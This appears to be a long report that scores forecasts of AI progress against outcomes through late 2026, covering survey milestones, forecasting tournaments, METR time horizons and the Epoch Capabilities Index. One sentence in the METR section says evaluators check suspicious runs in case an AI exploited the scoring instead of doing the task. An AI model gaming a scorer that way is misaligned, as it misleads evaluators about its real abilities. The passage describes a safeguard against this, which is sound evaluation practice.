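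Part of the disagreement may instead be about what counts as meeting a milestone. One milestone requires AI to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert with internet access. ChatGPT often made up facts in 2022, so a well-informed researcher could have denied that it met that standard. This explanation is much weaker for poker, because the result was public and three years old by then.

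The 2022 results don't change the 2016 panel's score, but they are a good reason not to trust new forecast dates just because researchers in the same field once made good forecasts.

### The survey after ten years

Respondents completed the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, so the ten-year forecast period ended in June 2026. Half of the respondents were asked directly for the chance that each milestone would be feasible within ten years, so the ten-year forecasts don't have to be interpolated from other answers. The median chances published by AI Impacts add up to 12.9 for the full list and 4.7 for the twelve milestones in the table below.

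The tally is this report's own. A milestone judged "met" in 2023 still counts as met, but one judged "not met" may have been met since, so the table lists it as open if there is no later verdict. Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to meet a milestone, a result as late as June 2027 could show that the milestone was feasible by the June 2026 deadline.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years | Evidence | Status |
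|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | Not met in 2023 | Open |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Pluribus, 2019 | Met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Not met in 2023 | Open |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 55% | Not met in 2023 | Open |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 50% | Not met in 2023, on thin evidence | Probably met |
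| Write simple Python programs | 50% | Language models by 2023 | Met, on one reading of the wording |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 30% | A robot's half-marathon, 2026 | Probably met |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | A song that reached number 58, 2026 | Doubtful |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 25% | Judges disagreed in 2023 | Probably met |
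| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | Inferred from later AI mathematics | Probably met |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems alone | 5% | AI proofs made with human guidance | Doubtful |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 1% | Not met in 2023 | Open |

The race is a good example of a feasible milestone that nobody has staged. Fortune (2026) reported that a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2026, in a time faster than the human record. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) gives its time as 50:26, against 57:20 for the fastest person, and says that it ran without remote control. Its average pace was about 11:57 per 5 km, faster than Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track record of 12:35 for 5,000 metres. The milestone specifies a race through city streets against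 the fastest runners, but a robot that holds this pace for 21 km should win one. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) also reports a 100-metre time of 8.86 seconds in August 2026.

The pop song is harder to judge. "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on Billboard's main US chart. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz"* (2026) describes evidence that it came from Treblo, a program that generates songs. Treblo's own detector rated the recording "very likely Treblo". Catlin's *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (2026) reports that Flexin eventually acknowledged using AI but maintained that it had nothing to do with the recording process. A producer who analysed the track thought Flexin had layered real vocals over Treblo's output.

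"Rubberz" missed the Top 40, and it may not have been the complete audio file from an AI system that the survey required. It also had a known performer, which helps a song reach the charts regardless of its quality.

The survey asked only for a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, though, and results on other charts are some evidence that AI can produce one. An AI-generated song topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025, according to Good Morning America's *What to know about the AI-generated country song* (2025). The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) reports that an AI-generated ballad led South Korea's Melon chart for three days a year later. But the country chart is much narrower than the Top 40, and Korean listeners may not share American tastes, so "doubtful" seems a fairer rating for this milestone than "met" or "not met".

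Alexander counted the essay milestone as met in 2023, but Levermore did not. Language models have improved so much since then that the dispute is probably over, though the survey also required the essay to get past plagiarism detectors. The case against counting the translation milestone as met was weak even in 2023. It rested partly on an informal poll of three bilingual people, who thought they could translate web pages better than AI.

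The Putnam verdict is inferred from a later result. In November 2026, an AI guided by a mathematician found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Five months earlier, in June 2026, the lab that built this AI could presumably have built one that matched the best Putnam entrants. The proof is weaker evidence for the research milestone, which requires AI to routinely think of theorems and prove them on its own.

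If "probably met" counts as met, AI has reached six of the twelve milestones, against 4.7 expected. As in 2023, the total obscures the fact that AI met a larger share of the milestones the researchers considered less likely. They gave four milestones a better than even chance, which implies 2.7 arrivals, but only poker is confirmed. Of the other eight, each given a 50% chance or less, 1.9 were expected and AI has probably reached five.

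The Brier score for the twelve milestones is 0.34 if the open and doubtful ones count as failures. If AI has also mastered laundry, LEGO and Angry Birds, the score falls to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% every time.

### Choosing the baseline

Adding the four "probably met" milestones to Levermore's ten gives at least 14 of the full 32, slightly more than the 12.9 expected. This suggests that AI is a little ahead of schedule.

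Respondents who gave years instead of probabilities predicted much faster progress. Their median answers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being met within ten years. If each milestone's chance rises evenly between the dates they gave and stays at 90% after the last one, the expected count is 18.4, so a count of 14 looks slow.

Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer and found 20 milestones with medians within ten years. That is not a forecast that all 20 will arrive in that time, because a milestone whose median is exactly ten years has only a 50% chance of arriving by then, so it adds 0.5 to the expected number of arrivals.

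Checking the other 18 milestones could settle whether progress is ahead of or behind the forecasts. They include reading a passage aloud like a voice actor, handling telephone banking and imitating a particular singer, and AI has very likely reached some of them since 2023. Five more would bring the count to 19, ahead of both baselines. Until someone checks, the count of 14 is a minimum, so AI has at least kept up with the lower forecast and may not have fallen behind the higher one.

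A person who already knows the results can usually find a baseline that gives the answer they want. AI is far ahead of the 2022 panel's forecasts, but in 2023 it was well behind the 2016 panel's dates for games. The answer also depends on the measure. Dividing the ten milestones reached by the 9.2 expected would suggest that AI moved about 1.1 times as fast as forecast, but the number of milestones reached does not rise in proportion to speed. By the 2016 dates, AI moving 1.5 times as fast would have reached about 15 milestones, or 1.6 times the expected number.

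To keep known results from influencing the measurement, evaluators can write down the list of milestones, the question wording, the cutoff and the rule for filling in missing probabilities before looking at any outcomes. The ten-year tally doesn't meet this standard because its twelve milestones were chosen after some of the results were known. Its evidence is also biased towards success, because reporters are much more likely to cover a robot that outruns every human than one that still can't fold a shirt.

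## How forecasts made since 2022 compare with what happened

Several forecasting exercises since 2022 are easier to score than the 2016 survey because their organisers fixed the questions and the rules for judging them before anyone knew the answers. Many questions also asked for a number, such as a benchmark score, which leaves less room for dispute than the 2016 survey's phrase "the best human players".

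### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI's scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The superforecasters expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. AI scored 50% and 68%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt had expected an even lower score on MATH, but he did much better the following year, when he forecast both scores for July 2023. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, fairly close to the middle.

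Superforecasters underestimated AI again in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

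| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios makes all four results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because multiplying assumes the questions are independent, and better language models led to all four results. If the four questions count as one, the ratio is closer to 3.

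Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, though superforecasters came closer. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters' good record on other subjects was therefore a poor reason to prefer their forecasts about AI.

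Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

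The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers therefore could not use accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, as they had hoped to do. This was a weak test, because it used only 38 questions and many were not about AI. More questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a better test. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

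Metaculus users also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The crowd's final forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of AI publications. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, though that could easily be chance. As in the 2016 survey, errors in different areas cancelled out, so the forecasts looked accurate overall, leaning towards neither fast nor slow progress.

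The overestimates are less informative than the underestimates. The computing questions were mostly about a ranking of supercomputers, which scientists use mainly for simulations and rarely for training AI. The number of new papers in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better when they forecast a year ahead. AI Digest's survey for 2025 attracted mostly people early in their careers who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

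| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixes to public Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
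| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups produced a forecast that was almost exactly right.

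On Cybench, some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of alarming regulators and the public. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected AI to approach the maximum score quickly, as it often does once scores start climbing, but progress slowed at around 80%.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. It actually grew about 4.8 times.

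Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On four of the five benchmarks, 77% to 87% of these ranges did contain it, so respondents had a reasonable idea of how uncertain they were. The share was 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue.

Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. Some people expect AI to improve quickly on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what AGI requires.

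### LEAP and two mistakes about trends

The experts on the LEAP panel expected much slower progress. According to Murphy and colleagues, in 2025 the median expert forecast a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but lower than the 40% that AI Digest's respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. AI reached about 40% by then.

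LEAP's coding forecast went out of date even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast soon after the survey closed, scoring 33%. The test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. One reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, which makes the advance look smaller.

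Most panellists also expected AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it passed that in April. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

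Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. But experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on most LEAP questions. Where they disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress.

Todd gives two main reasons for the errors in his forecasts. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often about halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

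The second reason is that Todd had not fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score, but people can easily see it as only two percentage points, like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Doubling cannot continue as a score approaches 100%, so it is more convenient to use odds, the share of problems AI solves divided by the share it does not. If the odds double at regular intervals, a score of 2% grows like this:

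2% → 4% → 8% → 14% → 25% → 40% → 57% → 72% → 84% → 91%

AI scores rise from 2% to 25% in four steps, and from 25% to 84% in the next four. A straight line through the first few scores will therefore give forecasts that are far too low.

On FrontierMath, the odds doubled about five times during 2025, as the score rose from 2% to 40%. Nine more months at that rate would give about 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But the result depends heavily on where the trend starts. OpenAI reported 24% for o3 in December 2024, only weeks after the score of 2%. Starting from 24%, the same method gives just 54%. A forecaster who uses the right kind of curve therefore solves only Todd's second problem, and still has to decide which trend will last.

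### Mathematics, the largest miss

Forecasts about famous unsolved problems were off by much more than the benchmark forecasts were. Several concern the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. When researchers made these forecasts, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

| Forecaster | When asked | Event | Forecast |
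|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| Median LEAP expert | August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | The same | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | AI solves one on its own and a journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |

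On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts in the subject.

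The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, took only a little longer. On 12 August, Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had failed to prove it but had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

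Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave such a result a 50% chance of happening within about 29 years, by 2054, but it happened in less than two. If the probability they assigned had risen evenly until 2054, it would have been only about 3% by September 2026. Their date was also slightly later than the one researchers gave in 2023, about 2050, despite a year of rapid progress in AI.

The LEAP forecasts are harder to judge because the question resolves positively only if a credible report from the Clay Institute says that AI solved the problem or that people solved it with substantial help from AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution, and for the Poincaré conjecture it took seven. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him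 to give only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians.

The question will therefore almost certainly resolve "no" for 2027, although AI has now solved two of the problems. A panellist who gave 10% would then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while one who correctly foresaw AI's progress and gave 90% would get 0.81. Even the 2030 question could resolve "no" if the institute takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture. For measuring AI progress against these forecasts, the dates of the proofs are therefore a better guide than the official resolution.

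The two-year rule justifies some of the low forecasts, but not those for 2040. Even with a seven-year delay, AI would have had until 2033 to find a proof. Yet the median expert gave only a 60% chance, and a tenth of the experts gave 10% or less.

The panellists' written reasons suggest what went wrong. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that panellists with low forecasts often thought such problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce, and some expected that AI would need an entirely new architecture. Panellists with high forecasts stressed that mathematical answers can be verified, and many cited AI's gold medals at the Olympiad. Todd had also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require new insight.

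Many forecasters who gave high estimates also relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year to 18 months. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it about two months after that period ended.

When AI reaches a milestone early, forecasters have to consider whether the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks this explanation was reasonable for earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis. People had named that problem in advance, more often than any other, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

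Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a stricter milestone, requiring an AI to operate independently. Neither result clearly meets it, since people took part in both projects. The question had only 17 forecasters, so its median is weak evidence of what people in general expected.

AI's progress in mathematics also surprised Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey for 2025. In January 2026 she gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would write a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In August, she judged on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI had met this milestone in spirit. AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Several readers objected that AI still could not explain its results well enough to write such a paper.

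### What came on time or late

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 were more accurate. In each of five areas, she had chosen one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing and a harder one that she put at 20%. By August, AI was somewhat ahead of her forecasts in playing and designing games, and roughly in line with them in making videos and organising events. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party (80%), and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests (20%). Cotra thinks weak reliability and judgement would be a serious problem in a real project of that size.

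She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks also made them easier for AI. That figure may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at ordinary work.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been fairly accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The use of AI at work has grown a little faster than the panel expected. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

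There is less evidence on robots, and it comes mainly from the 2016 survey. Robots have beaten human runners but have not yet reached the survey's laundry and LEGO milestones. The median LEAP expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland predicted only 2.2%, because expanding a fleet takes manufacturing capacity and permission from one city after another. When these forecasts resolve, they will help show whether experts are too optimistic about AI in the physical world.

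Company leaders have tended to expect too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their forecasts for 2025 as missed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it probably makes leaders look less accurate than a random sample would. Todd suggests that what leaders expect in six months usually takes six to 18 months, which would make them more accurate than most of the other groups he compared.

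The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress on quantitative measures than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on these measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. They thought most of the scenario's other predictions were on schedule.

### Which forecasts were too slow

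Most of the forecasts that greatly underestimated AI were about tasks whose answers a computer or examiner can check, such as contest problems, coding tests and proofs. Companies can train AI on these tasks by rewarding correct answers, and researchers can see immediately when it improves. Forecasts have been more accurate, or too optimistic, where success depends on reliability over a long project, physical equipment or many organisations changing how they work.

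Revenue is an exception to this pattern. It depends on millions of customers, yet it grew faster than almost everyone expected, so forecasters can't assume that AI's practical effects will always lag behind its test scores. A company can earn a lot of money from AI long before the effect is visible in GDP, because even $100 billion a year is small compared with a large economy.

There are fewer separate surprises here than missed forecasts. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and perhaps the Riemann proof all reflect the same speed-up since 2024, so someone who underestimated that trend would have been wrong about all of them. The errors before 2024 are more independent evidence, because different forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021 and 2022. Overall, the record supports expecting faster progress on checkable tasks than most experts do, but it gives much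 less reason to raise forecasts about robots or employment.

LEAP's panellists have already raised their forecasts of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how large that impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts had, raised their average more but still expected a slightly smaller impact. Both groups answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or proved the Riemann hypothesis.

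## Continuous measures in place of pass-or-fail milestones

Suppose a milestone requires AI to score 80% on a benchmark by the end of 2028, and no system does. The best score might be 78% or 20%, and it might have doubled in the past year or not changed at all. A forecaster who records only "not met" treats these cases alike, although AI could be months from 80% in one and decades away in another. Similarly, a forecaster who records only "not met" for AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players, treats it the same as a program that loses to beginners.

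If forecasters record each model's score, a milestone becomes a threshold on a curve, and every new model adds a point to the curve whether or not it crosses the threshold. Forecasters can also mark several thresholds on one curve and revise the expected dates for all of them together when the curve steepens.

Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty for long-range forecasts. According to *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, we can't forecast the benchmark scores of AI in 2035 because nobody has built benchmarks hard enough to challenge it. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid this problem by putting results from easy and hard tests on one scale.

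### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced its scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The scale measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should have a 50% chance of completing. That length is the person's working time, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

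METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

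The AI then attempts each task six times. Software scores most of the results, and people check suspicious runs in case the AI exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success for each task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and *b* = 0.6, the curve gives a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

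The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, so that steady doubling makes a straight line. Two points are enough for a rough estimate. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, the latter measured on newer and harder tasks. It therefore doubled 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),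 gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times that shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But changing the tasks can also change the estimate. When METR revised its test suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so a forecaster should not read that fall as AI speeding up.

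### From 27 hours to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 6.2 times the current horizon. Growing that much takes 2.63 doublings, or 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling, so public models would reach a one-month horizon in September 2027. The table repeats the calculation with other doubling times and for a working year.

| Doubling time | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) |
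|---|---|---|
| 89 days: METR's estimate in January 2026 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 3.6 months: METR's estimate in November 2026 | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7 months: roughly the trend from 2019 to early 2025 | June 2028 | July 2030 |

The choice of doubling time changes the one-month date by about 11 months and the one-year date by more than two years. An error in the starting point matters less because it shifts every date by the same amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however it treated uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. If METR's figures for those times were systematically off, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates by about four months at the current pace. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave harder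 tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

The date also depends on the required reliability. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the invented example, AI needs 2.3 more doublings to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time instead of 50%. That moves the date from September 2027 to May 2028.

All these dates assume that the trend continues. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November, METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so growth had not clearly slowed by then.

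Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was probably easier than it looked. This matters less for a forecast that starts at 27 hours, because Fithian found a steadier relationship between length and difficulty on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

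### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks instead of timing people. It uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, all on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

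*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when *C* equals *D*.

The index can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose, for example, that an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1.

- Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
- Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 20 points above A. It scores 27% on the hard one, which must therefore be 10 points above B.
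- Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 40 points above A.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with an uncertainty range for each. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The 11 November 2026 issue of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Within days, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at that rate.

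To see whether progress has sped up, a forecaster can fit one straight line to the best scores over time, then fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint. If the two lines fit much better and the later one is steeper, the trend has probably changed. Epoch AI cautions in its own summary of the Rosetta Stone work that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint allows.

A change in pace is also hard to detect early. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the best score would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points after six. Fable 5.2's score was above the earlier trend, but that could be a one-off jump. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score makes a measurement error less likely, but it came too soon afterwards to show whether the trend has become steeper.

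### Saturation

The ECI formula also explains why progress on a single benchmark can look uneven. The next table assumes that AI gains seven ECI points every six months and uses Epoch AI's slopes for two equally difficult benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08.

| Months | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
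|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124.4 | 1% | 16% |
| 6 | 131.4 | 5% | 25% |
| 12 | 138.4 | 19% | 36% |
| 18 | 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 152.4 | 81% | 64% |
| 30 | 159.4 | 95% | 75% |
| 36 | 166.4 | 99% | 84% |

Although AI is improving at a constant rate throughout, ARC-AGI scores would show almost no progress for six months, then a sudden leap, then a stall, while WeirdML scores would rise fairly steadily. ARC-AGI stalls because it saturates, meaning the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark can no longer separate them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says saturation tends to happen within one to three years.

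METR's tasks can saturate too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks.

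An index that merges benchmarks still needs new ones. The ECI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. If everyone stopped writing harder tests, the index would eventually be unable to rate the best models.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. A small rise in score may represent a huge gain in ability or almost none. Unless each point represents the same gain in ability, there is no clear answer to whether AI is accelerating.

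Forecasters can partly avoid this problem, because the date when AI crosses a threshold is the same whatever units they use. But they still have to decide which curve to extend, and a straight line on one scale may bend on another. A straight line is more convincing if it has predicted the results of later models well, but even then it may not continue all the way to AGI.

### Which level would count as AGI?

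Neither scale has a point marked "AGI". AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to add one in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts given a minute to answer a question, and a one-month AGI would have to beat experts given a month for a project. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, partly because people can split most longer projects into shorter tasks.

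A 27-hour time horizon does not make a model a 27-hour AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and a model only has to succeed at them half the time, rather than outperform most experts. METR's testers also start with little background on a task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could.

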